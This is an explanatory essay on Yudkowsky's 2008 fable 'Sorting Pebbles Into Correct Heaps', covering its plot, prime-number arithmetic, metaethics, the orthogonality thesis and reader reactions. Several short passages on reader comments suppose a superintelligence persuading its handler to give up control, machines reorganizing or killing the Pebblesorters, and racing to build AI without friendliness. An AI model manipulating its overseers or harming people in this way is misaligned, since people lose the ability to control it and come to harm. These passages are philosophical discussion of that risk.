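# "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps": what Yudkowsky's fable shows about intelligence, goals and morality

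## What happens in the story, and who wrote it?

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* is a short fable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI), who published it on 10 August 2008. Its characters, the Pebblesorters, value heaps of the "correct" size above everything else. They cannot explain what makes a size correct (the correct sizes are the prime numbers), and most of them assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would agree with them about heaps. The fable bears on what a very intelligent machine would want, and on the much older question of what, if anything, makes a moral belief true.

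Yudkowsky, then 28, had left school in the eighth grade and was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Global Catastrophic Risks' *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a profile from those years, he was trying to extend decision theory, the theory of rational choice, to agents that can change their own source code. The fable includes such an agent. He was also a founding director of the World Transhumanist Association, so the story's joke about "transpebblesorterists" makes fun of his own circle. The program of the Global Catastrophic Risks (2008) conference in Oxford lists his talk, "Rationally Considering the End of the World", on 18 July, about three weeks before the fable.

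The fable appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about how people can bring their beliefs closer to reality. The blog had a few dozen authors, but according to its *About* page, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote most of the posts until Yudkowsky moved to a new sister site, Less Wrong, in early 2009.

That summer he was writing about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, what could make them true and how anyone could know them. LessWrong's *Metaethics* contrasts it with ordinary moral questions, such as whether to steal from banks and give the money to the poor. Asking what goodness is, and how an answer about the banks could be right, is metaethics. Yudkowsky (2018) gathered 38 posts from June to August 2008 in *Metaethics*, and the fable is the thirtieth. According to the dates in *Against Modal Logics*, an essay on goodness came out the day before the fable, and another,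 "Moral Error and Moral Disagreement", came out late on the same day as the fable.

Yudkowsky tells this story without commentary, though he argues in his own voice in most of the neighboring posts. He explained his taste for stories to the science journalist John Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, saying that "nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience."

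### The plot

The Pebblesorters may be biological or synthetic, or only a dream. Nobody remembers why they came to care about heaps. The narrator suggests that the cause may have been runaway sexual selection, in which a mating preference and the trait it favors push each other to extremes, as with the peacock's tail. The narrator also suggests that more powerful minds may have made the species as a work of art and then abandoned it.

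Whatever the origin of this passion, Pebblesorter philosophers hold that the only good reason to eat, mate or take part in the economy is to sort pebbles. Correct heaps are the Pebblesorters' terminal value, which means something they want for its own sake. A commuter buys a train ticket to get to work, works for the pay, and wants the pay partly so she can spend evenings with her children. If she wants those evenings for no further reason, they are a terminal value of hers. A Pebblesorter who bought a ticket would ultimately be doing so to make correct heaps.

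They agree on all this but still quarrel over which heaps are correct. Early heaps were small, with 23 or 29 pebbles. Three thousand years ago, a Great Leader named Biko made a heap of 91 and proclaimed it correct, and his followers made many more. As the Bikonians lost power over the following centuries, the best educated Pebblesorters came to feel that 91 was wrong. They eventually scattered every heap of 91, including some great works of art and Biko's original heap of 91 different gemstones. No civilization since has seriously defended a heap of 91.

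The quarrels get worse as the heaps get larger. In the Great War of 1957, named after a heap size rather than a year, two countries fight over whether 1957 pebbles make a correct heap. They are Y'ha-nthlei, which Yudkowsky named after an undersea city in H. P. Lovecraft, and Y'not'ha-nthlei. The war is the first on the planet to involve nuclear weapons. It ends when At'gra'len'ley, a philosopher from Y'not'ha-nthlei, displays a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19. The sight is so persuasive that even the reluctant side agrees to stop building heaps of 1957, "at least for the time being". In the web text, the reluctant side is the philosopher's own country; in the book text, *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, it is the enemy, which makes better sense of the word "even".

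After the war, governments avoid taking a position on large heaps. A school of cynical philosophers, the Heap Relativists, concludes that pebble sorting has never progressed. Most people regard this as a philosophy of despair.

The dispute becomes urgent because the Pebblesorters may soon build AIs that can improve themselves. The Heap Relativists advise against building them, because such machines would not belong to the species *Pebblesorter sapiens* and might decide that heaps of 8 are correct. If anyone builds them anyway, the Relativists want bombs strapped to the computers so that the makers can force the AIs to build heaps of 7 instead.

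The majority find the idea of a planet-sized brain favoring heaps of 8 too absurd to discuss. They imagine Biko building an AI in his own primitive age, as an expected utility maximizer. Such an agent picks the action with the highest average score on a fixed measure of how good outcomes are, called its utility function. Biko's version would have rewarded heaps of 91. They reason that the machine would surely grow smart enough to see the mistake and rewrite its utility function to favor something sensible, like 101 or 103. So they press on at full speed, throwing algorithms together at random on big computers until some kind of intelligence emerges.

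The story closes with their evidence that smarter minds make smarter heaps. Civilizations have come to agree about heaps as they have grown richer and better educated. The Pebblesorters' nearest evolutionary cousins, the "Pebpanzees", make only heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally a stupid one of 9, and fish make no heaps at all. The last line is the question of why that trend would break.

### Three voices

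Most Pebblesorters are, in effect, realists about heaps. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. In *Whither Moral Progress?*, an earlier post in the same series, Yudkowsky mentions that burning a cat alive was once a popular entertainment. A moral realist can say that the crowd was doing wrong even though nobody in it thought so. Most Pebblesorters would likewise say that a heap of 91 was always incorrect, even when Biko's followers thought otherwise, and that people took a few centuries to notice.

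Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a person, culture or species. On this view, the burning is wrong by present standards and was acceptable by the crowd's, and there is no further fact about who was right. The Heap Relativists treat 91 the same way. They say it was once in fashion and later fell out of it. When their opponents give their favorite reply, "But… 13!", the Relativists answer that finding it persuasive is another convention.

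The Relativists' case has two parts, and humans have made both arguments. The first is the argument from disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) traces it to Sextus Empiricus, the ancient Greek sceptic, who observed that what one person thinks good another thinks bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. The Relativists point to the quarrels over large heaps and conclude that no heap is correct or incorrect by nature.

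The second part explains away the appearance of progress. Subhan makes this argument in *Whither Moral Progress?* He is one of two characters Yudkowsky had set arguing in an earlier post. His opponent, Obert, cites free speech, democracy and the end of slavery as moral progress. Subhan answers that a random walk would look just the same. If a society's values drift aimlessly for a thousand years, and its members then judge each past century by its distance from their present values, recent centuries will tend to lie closer than remote ones. The record will therefore look like a steady approach to the truth. Yudkowsky left the challenge open in *Whither Moral Progress?* and asked readers for answers.

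Oddly, the only people in the story who fear a machine that prefers heaps of 8 are the Relativists, who hold that it would be "no righter or wronger than us". Their own civilization's disapproval of such heaps is reason enough for them to want the bombs. The majority feel safe because they believe in correct heaps. Nobody in the story holds both that some heaps really are correct and that a machine might build incorrect ones anyway.

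The third voice is the narrator's. At the start the narrator is an outside historian who finds the species strange and wonders how it got that way. By the last third the narrator is stating the majority's thoughts without quotation marks. "That would just be stupid", said of heaps of 8, and the remark that any mind so stupid must be too dumb to be a threat are both Pebblesorter opinions, which the narrator delivers deadpan. The narrator never states the rule for correct heaps or corrects anyone, so the reader has to do both. One early commenter admitted to missing the prime numbers until another reader mentioned them. *[SEQ RERUN] Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* reprints the Less Wrong wiki's one-line summary of the story as a parable about a society that does not understand what its own values are.

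### The reassurances and their human originals

The majority give several reasons for not worrying about the machines. Each one imitates something that people believe about morality and intelligence.

| The Pebblesorters' reassurance | The human belief it imitates |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence would see at a glance which heaps are correct | A mind far more intelligent than ours would work out what is right, and do it |
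| Biko's AI would have rewritten its own utility function | A machine with a bad goal would notice the mistake as it grew smarter, and fix it |
| A mind that favors heaps of 8 is too dumb to be a threat | A machine with an absurd goal could not be clever enough to do much harm |
| It is futile to constrain how a superintelligence sorts pebbles | Programmers need not settle a machine's values in advance, since it will find better ones |
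| Richer, smarter, better educated civilizations come to agree about heaps | Moral progress follows wealth and education |
| Pebpanzees make poor heaps and fish make none | People are more moral than chimpanzees because they are more intelligent |
| Smarter minds equal smarter heaps | Moral progress follows intelligence, and will go on following it in machines |

Yudkowsky had once held several of the beliefs in the right-hand column himself. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalls how, as a teenager in the 1990s, he met the objection that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He dismissed it as denial, since his own code of ethics rested on his intelligence. He also thought a chimpanzee's limits supported his view: "just try explaining the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee" (the Prisoner's Dilemma is a puzzle in which each of two people gains by betraying the other,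 yet both do better if neither does than if both do). He concluded that superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task, must bring "supermorality" with it. The Pebpanzees in the fable play the same role as the chimpanzee in this argument.

By 1997 Yudkowsky had a more elaborate argument, which he describes and rejects in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reasoned that life either has a meaning or has none. If it has none, every choice is as good as every other, so one can ignore that possibility when deciding what to do and act as if life has a meaning. People have failed for millennia to discover that meaning, so they should build a superintelligence to find it. His answer to the objection that it might wipe out humanity was that either doing so was right, or nothing was right and there was nothing wrong with building the machine.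 Yudkowsky later traced the error to a premise he had not thought to write down, that whatever reasoning could compel an arbitrary mind to act must be the same thing people mean by "right". He had also not wanted to slow down with so many lives at stake, and in this he resembled the Pebblesorters, who want to go full speed ahead.

Some people seriously defended such views. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had proposed giving machines the goal of human happiness, which they would learn to recognize from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that a machine might satisfy such a goal by filling the world with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, that a machine better than people at reading expressions would "certainly not be fooled" by them. Most of the pebble-sorters similarly believe that a truly intelligent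 mind would not settle for heaps of 8. In *The Super-Intelligence (SI) speaks*, an imaginary dialogue that a critic wrote in reply to Yudkowsky's posts, a machine from the year 2100 tells a character named EY that successful thinking already contains universal terminal values, so a truly general intelligence must be friendly.

Belief in moral progress is widespread, and most of it has nothing to do with machines. Harris (2007), in *We Are Making Moral Progress*, found the progress "unmistakable" despite the horrors of the twentieth century. Project Syndicate's *Is There Moral Progress?* cites opinion polls in which large majorities worldwide reject racial, ethnic and sexual inequality, much as no Pebblesorter now defends a heap of 91. *Moral Teleology*, a scholarly book, presents a theory of the mechanisms that push societies toward moral improvement. The Pebblesorters take a similar trend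 in their own history and extend it to minds that have no part in that history.

They overlook the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. As a rough analogy, an accountant can use the same mastery of tax law to serve a hospital or a fraud, and a better accountant will serve either one better. The thesis applies this idea to whole minds and their terminal values. Yudkowsky gave his own short version in a list of statements that he put to the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), writing that intelligence "can be directed toward any compact goal", meaning any goal with a short description. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest too full of jargon to say whether he agreed.

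## Why prime numbers, and does human morality have such a rule?

The Pebblesorters have been following a simple rule, which is that a heap is correct when its size is a prime number, meaning a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide exactly. Eight pebbles form two rows of four, and nine form three rows of three, but seven form a full rectangle only if they all go in a single line. Any incorrect heap with more than one pebble can be laid out in two or more equal rows of at least two pebbles each.

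### The arithmetic

The simplest way to test a heap is trial division, which means dividing its size by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until a division leaves no remainder. Only primes need trying, because any heap that splits into sixes also splits into twos. The search can stop at the square root of the size. The square root of 91 is about 9.5, and two factors larger than that would multiply to more than 91, so if 91 has factors other than 1 and itself, at least one of them is 9 or less.

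Small heaps therefore take almost no work to check. For 23 the only primes to try are 2 and 3, and for 29 they are 2, 3 and 5. Biko's 91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, but it is divisible by 7, since 91 = 7 × 13. The mistake was easy to make because every smaller incorrect heap is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, except for 49, which is 7 × 7, and 77, whose repeated digit shows that it is a multiple of 11. Plenty of people who know their multiplication tables think 91 is prime. The Pebpanzees' occasional heap of 9 is the same kind of mistake at a simpler level, since 9 is the smallest odd number above 1 that is not prime.

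Larger heaps take more work to check. The square root of 1957 is a little over 44, so a Pebblesorter who knew the method would have up to fourteen primes to try, from 2 to 43. The first seven leave remainders, but the eighth, 19, divides 1957 exactly (19 × 103 = 1957), so 1957 is not prime.

| Heap | Primes to try | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2, 3 | 3 × 3, incorrect |
| 29 | 2, 3, 5 | No exact division, correct |
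| 91 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 7 × 13, incorrect |
| 103 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | No exact division, correct |
| 1957 | The 14 primes from 2 to 43 | 19 × 103, incorrect |
| 1973 | The same 14 primes | No exact division, correct |
| 108301 | The 66 primes from 2 to 317 | No exact division, correct |

This is why At'gra'len'ley could end a war by putting two heaps next to each other. The heaps held 19 and 103 pebbles, and 19 rows of 103 make exactly 1957. Finding the two numbers takes a search, but anyone who can multiply can check them without trusting At'gra'len'ley or knowing where the numbers came from. One reader of the fable said that multiplying two factors is easy, finding them is hard, and deciding whether a size is prime without finding its factors falls in between. Another reader guessed that the Pebblesorters' abilities lie somewhere between multiplying and testing for primes.

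No display that simple can prove a heap correct. If the two countries had fought over 1973, which is prime, a philosopher on the right side could only have shown fourteen attempts at a rectangle, each with pebbles left over, and then explained why nobody needed to try a fifteenth. Mathematicians can write shorter proofs that a large number is prime, but checking one takes much more work than looking at two heaps. In the comments under *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, one reader imagines the Pebblesorters switching on a machine that works perfectly and recommends a heap of 108301. Their legislatures spend the next decade debating whether to believe it, and somebody warns of "a slippery slope to 256". The machine is right, but showing that 108301 is prime by trial division takes 66 divisions, each of which leaves a remainder.

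A Pebblesorter can show in an afternoon that a large heap is incorrect, but may never manage to show that one is correct. Yudkowsky's history of the Pebblesorters fits this fairly well, since their two great moments of moral clarity are both rejections of heaps.

Another reader found the peace over heaps of 1957 hard to believe, since the Pebblesorters are persuaded by heaps of 19 and 103 without realizing that the two numbers multiply to 1957. Perhaps they are like native speakers who wince at an ungrammatical sentence but cannot name the rule it breaks. Their understanding of the argument does seem partial, because the losing side gives up heaps of 1957 only for the time being. Anyone who understood why 19 and 103 mattered would know that no later argument could make those heaps correct.

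### What the primes add

Yudkowsky could have given the Pebblesorters any standard, but he chose prime numbers, and whether a number is prime does not depend on what they think. Ninety-one is seven times thirteen, so a heap of 91 pebbles was not prime even when Biko was at the height of his power, and it would not have been prime even if every Pebblesorter who ever lived had admired it.

Because the correct heaps are prime, the Pebblesorters' progress is also real, at least by their own standard. A reader who knows the rule can check the Heap Relativists' claim that opinion has only drifted. The Pebblesorters turned against 91 and then 1957, which are both incorrect, while the heaps everyone has kept, such as 13 and 23, are all correct. Random drift would probably have thrown out a few correct heaps too. Two reversals are not many, but the agreed heaps have also grown larger over the centuries,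 as one would expect if the Pebblesorters were slowly improving. The Relativists cannot run this check because, like the other Pebblesorters, they do not know the rule. This progress is only in building prime heaps, though, and gives nobody else a reason to build them.

Outsiders can nevertheless follow the standard. Gibbons (2021), in *What is a prime, and who decides?*, borrows a scene from Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which a listener at a radio telescope hears pulses that count out two, three, five, seven, eleven and thirteen. No star or gas cloud is likely to produce that sequence, so the listener concludes that someone intelligent sent it. A Pebblesorter would presumably conclude that the sender was also good. Gibbons then asks why mathematicians cannot agree on how to define primes if primes are so universal. One old dispute is whether 1 should count. Such disputes cannot make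 Biko's heap of 91 correct, because 91 is 7 times 13 whether or not 1 is a prime.

The comments on the fable show how easily an outsider can pick up the rule. Readers apply it to cases that Yudkowsky never mentions. One asks whether it is wrong to murder a Pebblesorter for building a heap of 15. Another suggests that the builder may not have finished, and a third replies that the responsible thing would then have been to keep the pebbles in heaps of 13 and 2 until two more turned up. One reader wonders whether a shock artist would place a single pebble right beside a heap of 719, which is correct alone but badly incorrect if the extra pebble counts. These readers reason competently about Pebblesorter morality, though as far as one can tell none of them cares about heaps.

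The rule is also easy to miss, and the plot depends on that. According to *Prime Numbers* (2018), an introduction for young readers, primes seem to turn up at random on a small scale, and a pattern appears only on a large one. The gaps between heaps of 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 pebbles seem to alternate (4, 2, 4, 2, 4), but the next gap is 6.

One reader thought the pattern did more harm than good, since people were busy noticing primes when they should have been thinking about moral intuitions. This reader would have made the correct sizes entirely random, though still obvious to the Pebblesorters. Another answered that the pattern was the point, because the fable is about people whose judgments follow a procedure that they cannot state. (Whether human morality is a fixed computation of this kind is a question for later.)

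If the correct heaps were random, say 6, 14, 15, 40 and so on, they would have nothing in common except that Pebblesorters feel good about them. A heap would still be on the list or off it, and a tired or drunk Pebblesorter could still get one wrong. But At'gra'len'ley would have had nothing to show, because no heap would be evidence about any other. An outsider who had memorized the first hundred entries could not work out the next. The shortest full statement of the standard would be the list itself, whereas one sentence defining the primes covers every possible heap. Another commenter makes the same contrast in a sequel, where a traditionalist says that a Great Book already lists every heap up to 1957 and nobody needs more than that. A young researcher replies that a lookup table is useless for new questions, such as whether a heap of 300007 is correct.

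If the correct heap sizes were a random list, the Heap Relativists would also be much closer to the truth, because Pebblesorters would have little to discover about heaps except facts about themselves.

### Is there a human equivalent?

ShardPhoenix, whose comment alerted at least one other reader to the primes, objected that the basis of human morality is presumably far more complicated than "prime numbers = good", which makes the analogy "a bit strained". Another commenter said that humanity had never had an At'gra'len'ley and should not expect anything so simple, given our "godshatter" nature. Yudkowsky took that word from a Vernor Vinge novel and uses it for the idea that evolution, which in a sense had one goal, left humans with a great many separate desires instead.

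One reader proposed a short rule for humans, that people condemn whatever they think is likely to harm others. In reply, a second reader mentioned Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist known for finding that many people also condemn harmless acts that they see as disloyal, disrespectful or impure. A third asked which others count, and how much. Some people see a pig as a machine for turning corn into meat, and some see it as the moral equal of a human being. This reader held a view in between but admitted that both extremes were better defined.

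Complexity alone does not sink the comparison. A rule that took a thousand pages to write down could still settle every case, and people could still follow it by feel, as the Pebblesorters do. If anything it makes the human position look worse. A civilization with nuclear weapons has failed for three thousand years to state a rule that takes up one line. One commenter pointed out that even the Pebblesorters would have to work out how to generate the primes before they could build a machine they could trust, and thought this would be hard enough. (A machine might instead learn the rule from examples, which is another matter.)

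The more damaging objection is that people may share no rule at all, long or short. Pebblesorters disagree only because they make mistakes in arithmetic, and one reader observed that their disputes would disappear if they were better at it. The same reader thought that human moral disagreement is not just miscalculation, and that no shared standard exists, "not unconsciously, not waiting to emerge, just not". Another asked whether Yudkowsky meant that any two people, if wise and patient enough, could come to agree about everything through discussion. This second reader added that such agreement would be convenient for anyone hoping to build a machine with human values.

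The fable doesn't tell us whether human morality has such a rule, because Yudkowsky simply gave his characters one. It does show that people who share a rule can still disagree bitterly and for a long time. An observer of the Great War of 1957 who did not know about primes would have had every reason to think that the two countries had fundamentally different values, and would have been wrong. The quarrel over pigs could be like that. It could also be like a quarrel between a Pebblesorter and a creature that wants heaps of 8, where both sides have their arithmetic right and no demonstration with pebbles would settle the disagreement. It is hard for the people in the quarrel to tell which kind it is, even after it has gone on for a long time.

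A few years after the fable, a dispute broke out on Less Wrong over whether moral arguments ever work the way At'gra'len'ley's did. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) reviewed both sides in *LessWrong on morality and logic*. Yudkowsky had written about three people who come across a pie in unclaimed territory at the same moment. Zaire wants all of it. Yancy thinks a third each is fair. Xannon thinks it would be fair to give equal weight to everyone's idea of fairness. Yudkowsky held that, if nothing else distinguishes the three, fairness means dividing the pie equally, and the answer can then be calculated.

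Wei Dai, another Less Wrong contributor, replied that moral reasoning is nothing like logic. Every system of logic he knew of had a concept of proof and a way to verify, with high confidence, that an argument was a proof. Moral arguments have neither, and people constantly overturn them with further moral arguments. No further argument could overturn the two heaps' demonstration that 1957 isn't prime.

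Pigliucci thought Dai defined logic too narrowly, because it also includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, where mathematical proof makes no sense either. He gave little weight to the fact that people keep arguing about ethics, since people also keep denying evolution and climate change. He placed ethics closer to mathematics than to literary criticism, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about where the reasoning starts. Logic needs axioms, and he thought the axioms of ethics come from the biology of conscious social animals, so morality cannot be logic "all the way down".

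Pigliucci is probably right that an argument can be good without being a proof. But the Pebblesorters' peace depended on both armies being able to check the argument for themselves and already accepting the standard that made it relevant. In the pie case, everyone can check the division by three, but they have no agreed standard, since Xannon and Yancy are still arguing about what fairness requires and Zaire may not care.

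A commenter on Pigliucci's essay, brainoil, raised another difference by arguing that people's moral judgments shift with things as trivial as a smell in the room, so even if morality resembles logic, people keep changing the axioms. Pigliucci answered that they do but ought not to, and that the psychology and philosophy of moral judgment are separate subjects. That answer would be enough for a Pebblesorter. If a bad smell made a heap of 91 look correct, arranging the pebbles in seven rows of thirteen would show the error. For humans, the answer works only if there is a correct moral judgment for the smell to distract them from.

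*Are (sentient) pebblesorters possible?*, a question posted on Less Wrong in February 2026, claims that human values are always changing and questions whether a conscious being could have one value that never changed. Readers received the question poorly, and one complained that it mixed too many claims together. The fable offers a partial answer. To the Pebblesorters, their values must seem to have changed, since their ancestors admired heaps of 91 and they do not. Only someone who knows about primes can see that their standard stayed the same while their opinions about which heaps met it changed. Human values might also only seem to change, or they might really be changing.

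### Reasons, and a civilization that never noticed

Another commenter called the fable "a bit of a straw man" because Pebblesorters never try to give a reason for what they do, while people who work seriously on morality try to. A person can explain that nobody should drive drunk because the driver might kill someone, but a Pebblesorter asked what is wrong with a heap of 91 can offer a feeling or point to 13.

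This is not quite fair to At'gra'len'ley, who gave an excellent reason for rejecting one heap. But the Pebblesorters lack a reason for caring about heaps in the first place, and human reasons run out somewhere too. As another reader put it, "You can't unwind past your own intuitions." Killing is wrong because it takes away a life that someone wanted to go on living, and a person who asks why that matters will probably get no answer.

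Still, the objection has some merit. Human moral beliefs support and correct one another more than beliefs about heaps do. A man who is kind to his dog but indifferent to the pigs he eats may notice that his reasons for kindness to the dog also apply to the pigs, and revise one of his views. A Pebblesorter who is sure that a heap of 23 is correct learns nothing from that about a heap of 29. One commenter added that humans value human beings, among other things, whereas Pebblesorters value only heaps. A reader who thinks morality is by nature about people and what they owe each other may well feel that the Pebblesorters' values are not a morality.

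One reader who liked the fable said it "messed with my suspension of disbelief" that the pebble sorters had computers and algorithms but had never noticed the primes. The first reply was that the fable's readers would have missed a harder pattern, which is plausible, since some of them missed even this one. The critic said that this explained the flaw but did not remove it. Others answered that a thought experiment does not have to be plausible. Nobody objects that the trolley problem is implausible, for example, though it involves a runaway tram that will kill five people unless someone diverts it to kill one.

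Readers also disagreed about what would happen if a Pebblesorter noticed the rule. One expected despair, as if their civilization had lost its foundation. Another expected delight, because Pebblesorters want to build correct heaps and could now calculate which heaps are correct. A third agreed with the second about Pebblesorters but thought humans would feel listless if a box gave them all the answers, because people also want to feel that they have contributed something.

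The comparison with the trolley problem seems good enough as a defense of the fable. Yudkowsky needed a rule that his readers could see but his characters could not, which made the story somewhat less plausible. But the complaint about computers is more interesting when applied to humans. A real civilization with computers would have found the primes. People have had computers for about eighty years and moral philosophy for well over two thousand, and nobody has found a formula that matches their moral judgments as neatly as primality matches the Pebblesorters'. If human morality has a rule, it is very unlikely to be as short as the rule for primes.

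## What have readers taken from the story, and how is it cited?

Yudkowsky attached no moral to the fable, so readers supplied their own. One of them asked in the comments under *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, "I wonder—did we all understand this parable in the same way?" and answered, "I doubt it!" Readers who admired the story did draw lessons from it that partly contradict one another.

### The first readers

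Allan Crossman, an early commenter, took the main point to be that it is "positively dangerous to believe in an objective account of morality" when building an AI. Someone with that belief will expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover morality by itself, and so won't bother to program it to be friendly.

Believing in objective morality does this damage only if the builder also believes that any intelligent mind would find the true morality and then act on it. One early commenter held these beliefs apart and thought morality might have an objective basis, but had never expected more than a small share of possible minds to discover it. The commenter also called Yudkowsky's view of morality the best one to have, "pragmatically", for building an AI. That gives engineers a reason to adopt the view, but it doesn't show that the view is true.

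Another reader thought the story implied that the Heap Relativists were right, since there is no right way to sort pebbles. This reader left open whether there is an absolute morality for humans. If there is one and AIs are smart enough to find it, they will "rule us with it", and if they aren't smart enough, people will have to take their chances. The reader also pointed out that many people think morality governs how they treat other humans but not how they treat animals. AIs might likewise decide that they have duties to other AIs but none to humans, who would seem slow and stupid to them. The Pebblesorters worry that a machine might make the wrong heaps, but they never consider that its morality might leave them out.

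A more sceptical reader asked why the moral wasn't simply that chasing intuitions about correctness is a waste of time, since nearly everyone who reads the story sees the pebble conventions as arbitrary. Another replied that intuitions are all anyone has. A third disagreed, arguing that physics had once been just as limited and "we got better".

Other readers thought the Pebblesorters' real problem was that they didn't know their own rule. One reader wrote that the Pebblesorters' intuition worked well on small heaps and badly on large ones, so they would have done better to find the pattern and apply it to the hard cases than to fight over differing intuitions. They could also have programmed the pattern into the AI, instead of hoping its intuitions would match theirs or entering every special case by hand. This reader believed this was the main point of the story but admitted that it "went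 right over my head at first". ShardPhoenix similarly guessed that people need to understand how human morality arises, at a level basic enough to program, before they can be sure of building machines that follow it.

A commenter called Unknown drew almost the opposite conclusion, arguing that a superintelligent AI would easily see that the Pebblesorters were talking about prime numbers, even if they didn't see it themselves. As long as they told it to make "correct" heaps, it would never build heaps of 8, 9 or 1957. Unknown inferred that anyone who builds an AI able to communicate with people will give it a similar morality "without even trying".

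The first reply pointed out that Unknown could also tell that a heap of 8 was incorrect, and asked whether Unknown now planned to devote a lifetime to sorting pebbles. A longer reply came four years later, in the comments on *[SEQ RERUN] Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*. In its imagined conversation, a critic who has never heard of primes asks whether the Pebblesorters should switch on their AI. An elder says that the machine will make correct heaps because correctness is so easy to see. An outsider agrees that it will, but because any mind good enough at finding patterns to be powerful would surely find the primes. Even the outsider is only "pretty sure", although the rule for correct heaps fits on one line. Only the outsider has good grounds for confidence, and the commenter thought that people are in the elder's position when it comes to human morality.

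Unknown's argument also depends on an instruction that nobody in the story gives, since the Pebblesorters trust whatever emerges from their algorithms. Unknown wasn't worried about that either, arguing that if something matters, the AI will find it, and if nothing matters, being turned into paperclips doesn't matter. Yudkowsky had reasoned in much the same way in 1997, but by 2008 he regarded that reasoning as one of his worst mistakes.

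Yvain, the pen name under which the blogger Scott Alexander then wrote, posted a list of "things I get from this" that fits several of these readings together:

- Whether an act is right by the human moral system is no more relative than whether a number is prime.
- Which moral system humans use is arbitrary, just as nothing makes primes a better choice for the Pebblesorters than even numbers.
- A smart AI could follow the human system as well as people do, or better, and could settle the question of 1957 once and for all.
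- It would have to "want" to first. An AI told only to do whatever seems right to it would probably sit there inertly or fail spectacularly.

On this account, Unknown is right about what the machine could work out but wrong about what it would do. Readers had the most trouble with the second item. One replied that human morality is arbitrary only in the sense that it is "arbitrary" to prefer life over death. Another accepted that, from an objective point of view, avoiding harm is as arbitrary as making paperclips, but said that nearly everyone would still rather live in a utopia than become paperclips.

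Yvain thought the Pebblesorters would be best off with something like coherent extrapolated volition. This was Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on the wishes they would share. One reader guessed that such an AI would sort pebbles for the Pebblesorters, and took this as a sign that the proposal could "malfunction pretty badly". Someone replied, "Funny, I assumed that would mean it was working well". Another reader expected the AI to prevent murder, since dead Pebblesorters can't sort pebbles.

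Other readers thought the machine would kill all the Pebblesorters. The commenter's sequel about the Great Book ends with a machine that does exactly what its designer intended, reorganizing everything within reach, including the Pebblesorters, into correct heaps. The last survivor, a Heap Relativist, finally achieves enlightenment as the machine makes the philosopher part of a heap of 300007.

A few readers took quite different ideas from the story. One thought that control was the whole problem, since a ring in a bull's nose lets even a child lead it. The Heap Relativists' bombs are a similar idea. The reply was that a superintelligent bull would first become clever enough to talk its handler into giving the ring to somebody else. Another reader remembered an analogy from the physicist Frank Tipler. If a time traveler described our technology to the smartest man in Europe in the year 1000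 and asked what a civilization would do with it, the man would predict mile-high cathedrals in every city. We could build them, but it doesn't occur to us to want to.

Although the story makes fun of a species for racing to build AI, it led at least one reader to recommend doing so. The reader thought human goals might be as pointless as pebble heaps, and that perhaps humanity's only purpose was to bring about the next stage of intelligence and then disappear, as the Neanderthals had. In that case, the reader argued, it would be more rational to forget about friendliness and build a general AI as fast as possible, "before humanity destroys itself". Several people objected, and one asked, "'Better' by what standard?"

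### Reprints, a translation and a film

Yudkowsky kept using the Pebblesorters. Sixteen of his other posts from August 2008 to January 2009 link to the fable, ten of them from that first August. (One of the ten came out the day before the fable, so he must have added the link later, probably to point to the next post in the series.) He gives his own interpretation in these essays, especially in *The Bedrock of Morality: Arbitrary?* and the posts around it. Far fewer people seem to have enjoyed these essays than the fable, which has more than 200 points on Less Wrong, where readers vote posts up or down. The essay before it has 59 points and the one after it has 37.

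In July 2012, volunteers on Less Wrong who were reposting Yudkowsky's old essays in order reached the fable. One participant called it a favorite in the series on metaethics. Two others argued over whether Yudkowsky was a relativist. The first said he was not, because he believes that morality has a pattern. The second said he was "technically not" one, but thought his views were in practice closer to those of a naive philosophy student who professes relativism than to those of a student who rejects it.

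The fable later became a chapter of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), a collection of Yudkowsky's blog posts. One commenter had suggested that it would work better at the beginning of the metaethics series than near the end, because it would raise questions that the essays could then answer. The book does something like this, placing the fable between *Created Already in Motion* and *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, both of which Yudkowsky had published before it. The first argues that no argument can move a mind that has nothing in it to respond to arguments. The second is about words such as "beautiful", which hide the question of whose taste is being described. Someone who reads the three in a row gets a strong hint about how to interpret the Pebblesorters, a hint that the blog's first readers did not have in the same form.

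A reader named Kaj asked in the comments to include a Finnish translation in a book he was writing on developing technologies, because the story "really demonstrates the problem quite well". Yudkowsky agreed, and let him use up to four other posts before asking again. The story is on pages 190 to 192 of the book.

Rational Animations released an animated film of the fable on 10 January 2023. The narrator reads the story word for word, without added commentary. The announcement invited viewers to debate the story online, but asked those who already understood it to give only hints so they wouldn't spoil it for others. Some people still take the story as relativist. One commenter, near the end of the thread, praises it as a "subtle reminder that morals and values are relative", then complains that it assumes every highly intelligent system must have a goal. A 2025 retelling replaced the heaps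 with nests.

### Who links to it, and for what

The web page of *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* lists 91 links to it from August 2008 to February 2026, counting four posts twice because they appeared on two sites. All 91 links come from Less Wrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. Books and journal articles would not appear in the list, so it doesn't show how often academics cite the fable.

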